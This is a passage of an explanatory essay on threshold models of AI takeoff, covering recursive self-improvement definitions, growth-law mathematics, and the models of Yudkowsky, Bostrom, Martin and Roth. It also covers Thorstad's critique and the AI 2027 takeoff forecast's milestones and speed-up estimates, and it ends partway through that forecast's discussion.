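# Threshold models of AI takeoff: how they work and what they can show about recursive self-improvement

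## What a threshold model of AI takeoff is

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability at AI research to far beyond it. A threshold model estimates how long that period would last. It divides the period into growth phases, separated by set levels of ability called capability thresholds, and gives each phase its own rate of progress. It is also called a piecewise model because its phases are separate pieces joined end to end. A threshold might be the point at which AI can do all the coding at an AI company as well as the best engineer there. AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in 2025, comes with a takeoff forecast built on four such milestones.

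"Takeoff" also has an economic sense. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes a test that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2018, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. AI could advance quickly inside a few companies while world output barely grew, so there could be a takeoff in capability without one in output. Threshold models are mostly about capability.

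### Recursive self-improvement and its definitions

The usual explanation for why progress would change speed is recursive self-improvement, in which AI contributes to the research that produces more capable AI. The mathematician Irving John Good made the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that a machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

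Self-improving machines may not produce an intelligence explosion, although I. J. Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that ideas can become harder to find and that some input other than intelligence can limit progress. Suppose each machine does research twice as fast as the one before it, but each improvement takes four times as much research as the last. Each improvement then takes twice as long as the last, so progress slows even though the machines keep improving themselves.

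Whether recursive self-improvement has already begun depends on the definition. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, finds that some people apply the term whenever the capabilities of models help to improve models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and the strictest definition requires AI to run the whole process alone. In May 2026, for example, the AI developer Anthropic reported early signs of AI speeding up AI research, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called recursive self-improvement. But in June Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserved the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and said that "we are not there yet."

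OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, equates recursive self-improvement with fully automated AI research. But one of its two tests concerns speed, requiring a generational improvement in models to take a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. A lab could presumably reach that speed with people still choosing the experiments. In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Lermen wants to keep an older and much narrower sense, in which an AI rewrites the algorithm it is running on. Under that definition, even a thousand AIs doing research to train a separate successor would not qualify.

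In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the term more broadly, to include cases in which humans still do almost all the work and cases in which the gains soon taper off. This broader sense suits threshold models best, because such a model has to specify how strong the feedback is in each phase, and a definition that required acceleration would settle that in advance.

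"Intelligence explosion" also has no settled definition. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use it to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean that capabilities become infinite in finite time. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) requires only exponential growth, which never reaches infinity in finite time.

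### The minimal model

Number the growth phases 1 to n. Let Dᵢ be the width of phase i, meaning the amount of capability between its two thresholds, and let gᵢ be the rate at which capability grows inside it. The phase takes Dᵢ/gᵢ years, and the whole path takes

T = D₁/g₁ + D₂/g₂ + … + Dₙ/gₙ.

If three phases have widths of 4, 3 and 5 units, and rates of 1, 3 and 10 units a year, they last 4, 1 and 0.5 years, for a total of 5.5 years.

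| Phase | Width | Rate per year | Years | Share of total time | Years saved if the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 73% | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 18% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 9% | 0.25 |

The third phase is the widest and fastest, but it hardly affects the total time. Even an infinite rate there would save only the half year that the phase takes. A small percentage increase in one phase's rate shortens the total by about that percentage times the phase's share of the total time. Raising g₁ by 1% reduces T by about 0.73%, while raising g₃ by 1% reduces it by about 0.09%. The date such a model gives for superintelligence therefore depends mostly on the slow, early phases.

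How much the uncertainty about g₃ matters depends on the starting point. If takeoff is measured from the first threshold, the first phase is excluded, and the last phase makes up a third of the remaining 1.5 years. The uncertainty about g₃ then has a considerable effect on the total, but its effect is minor when the first phase is included.

The position of a threshold also matters. If the first threshold moves down by one unit, the widths become 3, 4 and 5, and one unit of progress happens at a rate of 3 instead of 1. This saves two thirds of a year, which is a larger saving than doubling the second rate would give. A looser definition of what the AI must be able to do at that threshold could be enough to cause this change.

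### Where the rates come from

The formula doesn't determine the rates. The simplest approach is to assume one for each phase, as the example did. The modeller may have good grounds for the numbers, such as surveys or past trends, but the acceleration from 1 to 3 to 10 is still an assumption, and it produces the short takeoff.

A second option is to set a speed at each threshold and interpolate, so that the rate climbs gradually across the phase. This is more realistic than a sudden jump, but the modeler must also choose how the rate climbs. Suppose the rate in the last phase rises from 3 to 10 instead of staying at 10 throughout. The phase then takes 0.86 years if the rate rises linearly with capability, or 0.97 years if it rises by the same percentage with each unit of capability, compared with the original half year. The speeds at both ends of the phase are still assumptions, so the acceleration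 is too.

The third course is to derive the rate from a feedback law, an equation that makes the rate of progress depend on the capability already reached. Ord writes it as dA/dt = f(A), where A is capability and t is time. Climbing from one level to another then takes the integral of dA/f(A) between them. This is the phase formula again, with infinitely many phases, each of width dA and rate f(A). A common choice for f is a power of A:

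dA/dt = kAᵖ.

Here k is a positive constant and p is the exponent, which Ord calls r. Chan and colleagues use r for a different quantity, the returns to research effort. As A rises, the percentage growth rate falls if p is below 1 and increases if p is above 1. Which happens depends on whether better AI speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down. Cunningham and colleagues express this balance as a condition for self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs.

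Only this third kind of model explains acceleration rather than assuming it, because its calculation could have shown no acceleration. Even a feedback law contains assumptions, though. Ord observes that the choice of a power function strongly affects the results of the usual equations, because it forces every curve that outpaces all exponentials to reach infinity at a definite date. If f(A) is instead A log A, growth still outpaces every exponential but stays finite at every date.

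### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

The growth laws behind these models differ most visibly in how long each doubling takes. In every row of the table, capability starts at 1 and takes a year to double for the first time.

| Growth law | Exponent p | From 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 | From 8 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years |
| Exponential | 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
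| Hyperbolic | 2 | 1 year | 6 months | 3 months | 6 weeks |

Linear growth adds the same amount each year, so doublings get longer. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor each year. In the hyperbolic row, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the total time, 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, never exceeds 2. The curve therefore passes every finite level before the end of the second year, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to follow such a curve to its end, and treats the singularity as a sign that the model must stop applying at some earlier point. A hyperbola can still describe the years before that point well.

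Growth rates can keep rising without growth being hyperbolic. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continues, the measure eventually outgrows every exponential, but it remains finite at every date.

A threshold model with finitely many phases, each with a finite width and a finite positive rate, cannot produce a singularity, meaning infinite capability in finite time. Each phase adds a finite amount of capability in a finite time, so the model reaches its last threshold on a definite date. If the last rate then continues forever, capability grows without limit but is finite at every date. A singularity would require infinitely many phases whose durations add up to a finite time, for instance phases of width 1 at rates of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

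So the worked example contains no intelligence explosion as Cunningham and colleagues define it, but it does contain one as Chan and colleagues define it, if AI causes the speed-up. The advance made in the last phase takes six months and would have taken five years at the initial rate.

### The problem of the scale

So far we have treated capability as a quantity with a unit, but there is no agreed unit. Ord notes that people disagree about what intelligence is, and so about which of two systems has more of it. He adds that even if everyone agreed on the ranking, nobody would know what numbers to attach to it, and we can't calculate a growth rate without those numbers.

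The second difficulty arises in chess, where strength is measured unusually well. The Elo ratings of chess programs have risen roughly in a straight line over time. But Elo is the logarithm of another measure of strength, in which the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. On that measure, the same programs have improved exponentially. Ord finds it unclear which description is better.

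The same thing happens with METR's time horizon, a measure that takeoff forecasts often use. It is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a skilled human would need. According to Anthropic, this length has been doubling about every four months, or growing about eightfold each year. If the thresholds are at 1, 8 and 64 hours, a system on this trend would cross them a year apart. Measured in hours, the two phases have widths of 7 and 56, so the threshold model has an eightfold acceleration in the middle, from 7 to 56 hours a year. Measured in doublings, both phases have a width of 3 and a rate of 3 a year, so the same AI progress shows no acceleration.

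Here the kink came from averaging a smooth curve over each phase. A sharp change of slope is harder to remove. Taking a logarithm bends the lines on either side but leaves the ratio between the two slopes at the threshold unchanged. The change disappears only if the new scale also has a kink at the threshold. In a threshold model it may well have one, because the modeller chooses the width of every phase. If we relabel the widths in the worked example as 4, 1 and 0.5, the rate is 1 throughout. The thresholds still fall at 4, 5 and 5.5 years, because changing the scale doesn't affect the dates, but every claim about speed between them depends on the units.

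Ord shows that singularities depend less on the choice of scale than growth rates do. If A goes to infinity at a certain date, so does log A, whereas A can grow faster than exponentially when log A does not. But a singularity on one scale may not appear on another if only one of them has an upper limit. Suppose a system gets 90% of its tasks right, then 99%, then 99.9%. Its average number of tasks per failure rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000, and becomes infinite on the day it stops making mistakes. On that same day, its percentage score reaches 100. Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like this. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but a system could have that and still lack, say, creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

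The same difficulty arises in policy. OpenAI's test for recursive self-improvement requires a "generational" improvement in a fifth of the time it previously took. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the company gives no operational definition of such an improvement and no metric for judging whether two of them are equivalent. Without such a metric, the fivefold speedup is not well defined.

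One way around the problem is to measure widths in time, as the AI 2027 takeoff forecast does. The width of a phase becomes its human-only time, the number of years human researchers would need to cross it without AI help. The rate becomes a progress multiplier, the number of times faster the work goes with AI. The worked example can be read as phases of 4, 3 and 5 human-only years, crossed at 1, 3 and 10 times human speed. Everyone understands this unit, but the widths become estimates of a history in which researchers reach superintelligence without AI help, which nobody will be able to observe.

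## Simple equations in which the growth law changes at a threshold

The simplest models of takeoff are single equations in which the growth law changes once AI takes over its own improvement. People improve AI until that threshold, after which AI does most of the work and the rate of progress depends on how capable it already is.

### Yudkowsky's engineers on their own chips

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described such a change in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008). He began with Moore's law, which he took to mean that computer speed doubles every eighteen months. He then supposed that the chip engineers, along with the rest of the economy, were software running on the chips they produced. Each doubling would still take the engineers eighteen months of their own time, but after the first doubling they would run twice as fast. The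 second doubling would therefore take nine calendar months, the third four and a half, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into thirty-six months.

In symbols, let y be the research time that the engineers have lived through, and let chip speed grow as eʸ. The engineers live at the speed of their chips, so

dy/dt = eʸ,

and y reaches infinity at a definite date. Chip speed itself follows the hyperbolic law with exponent 2. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, had also arrived at hyperbolic growth in 1985.

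Yudkowsky's test for strong feedback is to raise capability from outside and see how much the rate of progress changes. He guessed that if Intel's human engineers in 2008 had received sealed computers from 2018, the next doubling might have taken seventeen months instead of eighteen, so using computers to design computers is weak feedback. If the engineers were themselves software running on the chips, receiving chips six doublings ahead of their own would make them progress 64 times as fast, which is strong feedback.

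He called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and said it covered only faster minds, not smarter ones. The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that growth factors can encourage one another in a loop without growth accelerating, and that the model left out factors that even the simplest growth models include. Yudkowsky agreed that most AIs would not take off this way. He wrote that the loop could stall for a billion years if returns went flat.

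### Bostrom's crossover

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the idea in a more general form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). If A is capability, then

dA/dt = O/R.

O is optimisation power, or design effort weighted by its quality. R is recalcitrance, the effort needed to gain one more unit of capability. The equation is true by the definition of R, and it yields no predictions until someone specifies how O and R change as A rises.

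Optimisation power comes partly from people and partly from the AI itself. Bostrom's crossover is the point at which the AI starts to supply more than everyone else combined. Well beyond that point we can ignore the people. Suppose also that the AI puts all its capability into research, so that O = A. The outcome then depends on recalcitrance:

- If R is a constant k, then dA/dt = A/k, and capability grows exponentially, as e^(t/k).
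- If R falls as 1/A, then dA/dt = A², and growth is hyperbolic.
- If R rises in proportion to A, then dA/dt is constant. Growth is linear, even though the AI is doing all the work of improving itself.

Bostrom's own example uses falling recalcitrance. Before the crossover, a constant human effort doubles capability every eighteen months. Constant effort can produce exponential growth only if recalcitrance falls as 1/A, and Bostrom lets it go on falling. After the crossover the AI's effort is added to the human effort. If we measure capability so that A = 1 at the crossover,

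dA/dt = k(1 + A)A, with k = ln 2/18 per month.

Reaching capability level A then takes 18 × log₂(2A/(1 + A)) months from the crossover. Capability doubles after 7.5 months, quadruples after 12.2 and becomes infinite after 18.

The assumption about recalcitrance produces the singularity, so the model is only as credible as the reasons for that assumption. Bostrom expected recalcitrance to be low partly because a new AI could draw on spare computing power and on text it had not yet read. *Superintelligence 6*, a post from an online reading group on the book, called the case for a fast takeoff weak. Such reserves provide only a one-time gain, and AI developers had probably used them up.

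### The crossover without a switch

Bostrom's example ignores the AI's contribution until the crossover and then counts it in full, so the growth rate doubles at a stroke. A smooth version counts both contributions from the start. With constant recalcitrance, it is

dA/dt = h + rA.

Here h is human effort and r is the strength of the feedback, not the returns parameter that economists use. Growth is nearly linear at first and becomes nearly exponential.

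If h = 1, r = 0.5 and A = 0 at the start, the solution is A = 2(e^(t/2) − 1). The human and AI contributions are equal when A = 2. A piecewise version would use linear growth at rate 1 up to that point and exponential growth at rate 0.5 after it.

| Capability | Smooth equation | Piecewise version |
|---|---|---|
| A = 2 | 1.39 years | 2.00 years |
| A = 20 | 4.80 years | 6.61 years |

The piecewise version reaches the target 1.8 years late because it uses only the larger of the human and AI contributions instead of their sum. It leaves out the AI's contribution before the threshold and the humans' contribution after it. At the threshold, where the two are equal, its rate of progress is half the true rate. The delay is longer for higher targets but never exceeds two years.

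This error came from the rates used, not from dividing the path in two. A piecewise model with average rates of 1.44 and 5.28 units a year would give both dates correctly, but the modeller would need the smooth solution, or equally good evidence, to find those rates.

The smooth curve has no kink at A = 2, the crossover point where the progress multiplier reaches 2. The rate of progress, h + rA, doubles every 1.39 years both before and after that point.

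If r is 0.25 instead of 0.5, A reaches 20 after 7.17 years instead of 4.80. The equation doesn't determine which value is right or how capable a system with A = 20 would be, so it can't provide a date. It does show that with constant recalcitrance and constant human effort, growth approaches an exponential and never becomes hyperbolic, however strong the feedback.

### Martin's gradual switch

Martin (2020), in *Modelling Continuous Progress*, kept Bostrom's falling recalcitrance but replaced the sudden switch with a gradual one:

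dA/dt = (c + s·f(A)·A)A, with f(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−d(A − A\*))).

The outside world contributes a constant effort c. The function f is the fraction of the AI's capability that it can usefully apply to improving itself. f rises along an S-shaped curve from near 0 to near 1, passing one half at A\*, the level Martin identifies with artificial general intelligence (AGI). Martin chose the S-curve on the assumption that self-improvement develops like most other technological capabilities. The sharpness d determines how abruptly f rises, and an infinite d gives a step, as in Bostrom's example. The strength s scales the AI's contribution.

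Lowering d made growth in his curves rise above the old exponential trend earlier and made the change to faster growth smoother. With d = 0.5 the system reached AGI at time 1.5, but with a sudden switch it reached AGI only after time 2. Changing the outside effort or the level A\* mostly moved the curves earlier or later without changing their slope.

To see why a gradual switch brings the dates forward, suppose outside effort alone doubles capability every year, starting from 1. The threshold is 3, and s = 1.

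| Switch | Start to threshold | Threshold to singularity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden (d infinite) | 19 months | 5 months | 24 months |
| Gradual (d = 1) | 13 months | 6 months | 19 months |

The gradual switch makes the takeoff slightly longer, because at the threshold the AI can apply only half its capability. But the AI has been helping since well before the threshold, so both the threshold and the singularity come sooner. In this example, the gradual version reaches its singularity at about the time the sudden version reaches the threshold.

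Paul Christiano made the same point without equations in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), where he wrote that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. Yudkowsky called this phrasing disingenuous. In Christiano's view, AI continues the acceleration that economic history already shows, and a fast takeoff needs no break in that trend because a single hyperbolic growth curve is enough to produce it.

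Martin also tried Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, which requires world output to double over four years before it first doubles in one year. He set s = 5 and scaled the results so that the economy initially doubled every 23 years. With a gradual switch, the next doublings took 9 years, 4 years and about 1 year, which passes the test. With a sudden switch, two doublings took 23 years each and the next took about a year. Martin called this scaling "irresponsible", and these were only the second settings he tried. The result shows only that a continuous model can pass the test, not that the economy will.

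### How steeply returns must rise

The computer scientist Aaron Roth built a toy model to find out which returns to research would produce an explosion. Let E be all the research done so far and A the AI's capability. The AI does research at a rate proportional to its capability, so dE/dt = A. Capability depends on accumulated research, A = f(E), and the shape of f determines how both grow.

| Capability as a function of research | Growth over time |
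|---|---|
| log E | Very slow: below 17 after a million steps |
| √E | Linear |
| E^(2/3) | Quadratic |
| E | Exponential |
| E² | Infinite at a definite date |

In general, if A = Eⁿ, capability follows the power law of the previous section with exponent p = 2 − 1/n. Growth is exponential only when n = 1. It is polynomial for any smaller n and reaches a singularity for any larger n. Roth doubted that AI design would avoid diminishing returns, so he thought an explosion unlikely.

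The conclusion depends heavily on what counts as diminishing returns, though. Roth treated n = 1 as the case without diminishing returns, where each discovery adds the same amount of capability. Readers replied that a discovery more often improves efficiency by a percentage, say 10%. If so, capability grows exponentially with research, and Roth's model becomes Yudkowsky's equation for engineers running on their own chips, which has a singularity. Roth accepted that this was plausible.

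The same model can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on an empirical fact about research. Yudkowsky later called this fact "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and made it the key issue in his analysis of the intelligence explosion.

### Reasons to expect a real threshold

In all these equations, the modeller decides whether to include a sudden change. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map disagreements about AI risk, separates the question of whether feedback will accelerate AI development from the question of whether that development will include a sudden jump in capability. By its account, Yudkowsky expects both an intelligence explosion and a jump, Christiano expects an explosion without a jump, and Hanson expects neither.

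One argument for a jump comes from human evolution. Human and chimpanzee brains have much the same parts and differ anatomically mainly in size, with ours three or four times larger, yet only humans have been to the moon. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website for the book If Anyone Builds It, takes this as evidence that small improvements can add up to a sudden difference in what a mind can do. It compares the effect to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces 0.99 new ones on average, a thousand neutrons die out within a thousand generations, but if each produces 1.01, they grow to 21 million in that time.

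The chain reaction shows how a smooth change in a cause can produce an abrupt change in the outcome. The strength of the feedback crosses a threshold, as when n passes 1 in Roth's model. This could happen without a jump in capability, while AI systems themselves improved smoothly.

Yudkowsky claimed only that the gap between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests" a critical threshold, in a passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he guessed that one improvement in the human line had led to another. He expected a discontinuity in AI once a system understands how to do AI theory as human researchers do, according to a passage quoted in a comment on *Hard Takeoff*. *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges that nobody knows where the thresholds lie or how close current systems are to them.

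Christiano responds, according to *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, that evolution selects for fitness in the current environment and not for intelligence. Intelligence could rise quickly once it began to improve fitness, because evolution had neglected it before. AI developers are trying to raise capability all the time, so they should leave fewer large gains to be found later. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises this response, but writing the critique made its author only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff. The human case is a single example from a different process. It makes a threshold in AI somewhat more plausible but doesn't show where to put the threshold in a model.

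Human bottlenecks are a better reason to expect a steep change. Suppose AI does part of the research much faster than people could, while people do the rest at their usual speed. The table shows how much faster the research as a whole goes.

| Share of research that AI does | AI works 100 times faster | AI works 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 50 | 91 |
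| 100% | 100 | 1,000 |

When AI does 90% of the work, making it ten times faster hardly helps, because the remaining human work takes most of the time. Automating the last 1% then speeds up research twofold in the slower AI's column and elevenfold in the faster AI's column. So full automation could be a real threshold, and the faster the AI, the sharper it would be. Other bottlenecks could remain, though, because experiments also need computing power, and automating the last human task doesn't make them run faster. The change could also take years if the last few tasks were hard to automate.

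### The case for gradual change

Christiano's main argument for a gradual takeoff is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. So before anyone builds an AI that transforms research, someone will have built one that speeds it up noticeably, and before that, one that helps a little. Steam engines developed this way. Early ones pumped water inefficiently, and it took decades of improvement before one could move its own weight.

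Some inventions don't work at all until they are nearly complete. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* gives the example of whole brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a brain. Someone who had completed 99% of the work would presumably have far less than 99% of the ability. The size of the last step also depends on how many pieces are missing. If AI is two breakthroughs of similar size away from human level, the last one covers half the distance, but if it is a hundred away, the last one covers 1%.

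Christiano also expects that when AI takes over from human researchers, it will be improving AI at about the pace they were, because if it were much faster, it would have taken over earlier. This is true by construction in the equation h + rA, where the two contributions are equal at the crossover. But the argument assumes that capability rises continuously. If a breakthrough suddenly raised A from 0.2 to 20, the progress multiplier in the example would jump from 1.1 to 11, with no period in which AI and humans contributed about equally.

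So the disagreement is largely about how useful systems are just below the threshold. If they are nearly as useful as those just above it, the smooth equation is the better model.

### Thorstad on sustained growth

David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) makes the most detailed philosophical case against this family of models. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that AI could approach human intelligence, but he doubts that accelerating growth would continue until machines were several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

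He compares it to world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960 a famous model fitted a hyperbola to population growth and projected an infinite population by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The hyperbola described a period of past growth well but was useless for predicting later growth.

Thorstad gives five reasons to expect something similar for AI. First, the claim is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence. Second, good ideas become harder to find. Drug companies won more than forty approvals per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Third, a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If nine tenths of the process speeds up and the rest doesn't, the whole can go at most ten times faster. Fourth, there are physical limits, and transistors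 are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Fifth, he argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

Thorstad accepts that growth may be proportional or better for a while. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that a 10% gain in intelligence would produce at least a 10% gain in the next generation of machines, citing how much more Alan Turing designed than an average person could have. Thorstad sees the Turing example as one observation from the early days of computing, before researchers had used up the easy ideas. It can't show that the same proportion would hold over many rounds of self-improvement.

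Critics have replied that progress can still accelerate as ideas get harder to find, since the AI's research output may grow faster than the difficulty. The researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make a version of this reply, arguing that growth can still feed on itself if returns to new ideas diminish slowly enough. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* counters them with evidence of falling research productivity. Erdil and Besiroglu's claim is mathematically correct, and Thorstad does not treat diminishing returns as decisive. He asks for evidence that AI research meets their condition, which an equation can't provide.

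Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom's falling recalcitrance only partly succeeds. Bostrom cited Moore's law as a rough example of steady doubling from constant effort. Thorstad answers that the research effort behind each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so recalcitrance was rising. But Bostrom's equation defines recalcitrance as the effort per unit of capability, not per doubling. With a doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold over that period, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of roughly 165,000. If capability were measured in transistors per chip, recalcitrance would have fallen nearly as fast as Bostrom assumed, and the equation would still produce a singularity.

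Thorstad's argument therefore depends more on his claim that intelligence does not keep pace with hardware. He cites a survey in which exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. But the chess and Go gains are linear only because Elo ratings are logarithmic. Twice the hardware can also run twice as many copies of an AI, which adds to research even if each copy is no more intelligent. The feedback depends on how much more research a given increase in capability makes possible, which neither chess ratings nor transistor counts measure.

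Another reply is that Thorstad does not distinguish a takeoff lasting days from one that accelerates over years. His objections are much more damaging to the first. A bottleneck that limited research to ten times human speed would rule out a singularity, but not the previous section's three-phase example, in which the last phase runs at exactly that speed. Thorstad also concedes that diminishing returns may not severely hinder a modest advance beyond current knowledge. They matter more over a long final phase. If they slowed the example's last phase to human speed, the whole path would take 10 years instead of 5.5.

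## The AI 2027 takeoff forecast: a threshold model built from expert judgement

The equations in the previous section could not give a date because they contain no estimate of how much research remains or how far AI would speed it up. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) supplied both estimates for the AI 2027 scenario in *Takeoff Forecast*, using small surveys and a good deal of their own judgement. Their forecast is the fullest worked example of a threshold model, and it shows clearly how forecasters can turn opinions about research into a date for superintelligence. They replaced it in December 2025 with a simulation called the AI Futures Model, so its dates are no longer their forecast.

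The AI 2027 takeoff forecast assumes that AI able to do all of an AI company's coding arrives in March 2027, as it does in the scenario, and estimates that the takeoff then lasts about a year. A companion piece, AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), estimates when such AI will actually arrive. Lifland's own median at the time was 2030, as he recalled in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026).

Kokotajlo and Lifland also hold training compute fixed, so all progress has to come from better software. They expected the feedback through software to be stronger than the feedback through hardware, because a company can use a better algorithm almost at once, while better chips take a long time to produce in quantity. Forecasters call accelerating progress on a fixed stock of hardware a software intelligence explosion.

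### The four milestones

The forecast has four capability thresholds:

- **Superhuman coder (SC):** AI that does the coding tasks of AI research as well as the company's best coder, but 30 times faster. With 5% of its computing power, the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers.
- **Superhuman AI researcher (SAR):** AI that matches the best human researcher at all of AI research, with the same advantages in speed and numbers.
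- **Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR):** AI that exceeds the company's best researcher by twice as much as the best exceeds the median one, again at 30 times the speed and with 30 times as many copies.
- **Artificial superintelligence (ASI):** AI that exceeds the best human professional at every cognitive task by twice as much as the best exceeds the median one. Here the comparison covers a whole field, not one company.

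The factor of 30 applies to how long a task takes, excluding time waiting for experiments to run. "Twice as much" means squaring the ratio, so if the best researcher's work is worth three times the median researcher's, an SIAR's work is worth nine times the best researcher's.

Research taste is the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. An SC usually doesn't have enough of it, so a few elite scientists choose the experiments and direct large teams of AI coders. But if coding turned out to be the last skill AI acquired, the first SC would also have enough research taste and would already be an SAR.

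### The forecast in numbers

| Milestone | Median date (80% interval) | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 | 15% chance of 0; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) |
| SAR | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) |
| SIAR | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) |
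| ASI | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 | |

The first phase would take humans four years without AI, or 0.8 years at a constant five times human speed. The simulation gives a shorter median of 0.3 years because the speed multiplier climbs towards 25 as the AI approaches the next threshold. The second phase also takes 0.3 years, and the last takes 0.16.

The three median human-only times add up to 118 years, which the forecast compresses into 13 months in its median case. Its intervals still leave at least a one in ten chance that ASI arrives after 2100, because software progress on fixed hardware might stall.

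In the scenario, ASI arrives in December 2027, four months before the forecast's median. Matching the forecast exactly would have been hard because changing the pace of events meant rewriting much of the story. Lifland told AXRP that the forecast had influenced the spacing of the milestones but was mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning.

### From coder to researcher

To estimate the first human-only time, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagined that the company had an SC but could not use it for research. They then asked what the company's human researchers would still have to do to build an SAR.

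| What is missing | Probability | Human-only time (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | 0 |
| New training tasks that need no more compute | 25% | 2 years (1 to 4) |
| New training tasks that need much more compute | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |
| A scientific advance, such as learning from less data | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |

The forecasters gave the first case 15% because people are bad at guessing which skills AI will find hard. They combined the other three into one distribution with a median of 4 years. Judging by the past decade of AI progress, they thought a scientific obstacle should take years to overcome, but not decades. They added that most obstacles serious enough to prevent an SAR in 2027 would also have prevented an SC that year. This argument depends on the SC arriving early, so the assumed starting date affects the length of the takeoff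 after all.

These years are not based on a survey. Lifland told AXRP that they were the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them.

The SC's multiplier of 5 also came from the forecasters themselves. They assumed that coding would become about 100 times faster, but that experiments would still have to run and people would still have to interpret them. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore listed the ways near-instant coding could get more out of the same computing power, and guessed a range for each. Later they made a similar list of the further gains from an SAR.

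| Source of the speed-up | With an SC | Further gain with an SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrating compute on the best project | 1.5 to 3 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Running smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Wasting less compute, through debugging and early stopping | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Running more informative experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Blind spots shared by identical copies | 0.8 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 |
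| Better research taste from more thinking | | 2 to 8 |
| Better research taste from better thinking | | 1.5 to 5 |

To see the reasoning behind the first row, suppose a team has 20% of the company's compute. Today, giving it all of the compute might make it only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while the team wrote code. If coding took no time, the team might go almost five times as fast, so it would make sense to concentrate the company's compute on its most valuable project.

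Multiplying the SC's ranges together gives 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland rounded this down to 5 and called it "just a guess". They had not counted the small amount of help an SC would probably give with choosing experiments, but the same method gave an implausibly high answer for the SAR.

Interviews with AI researchers by the research organisation Epoch AI give some independent support to the idea that coding takes up much of the work. The researchers described planning as vital but relatively quick, and engineering as more time-consuming. But they differed greatly over how fast automation would come, and saving them time doesn't speed up research as much if they end up waiting for experiments.

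### Three estimates for the superhuman researcher

Adding the SAR's further gains to those of the SC gave a multiplier of 417, with a 90% interval of 130 to 1,900. Kokotajlo and Lifland set this aside because it "feels too high". One likely reason is that the gains overlap. For example, stopping an experiment early saves less if a better design has already made it smaller. Whatever the reason, the problem also affects the SC's multiplier, which was estimated only by this method.

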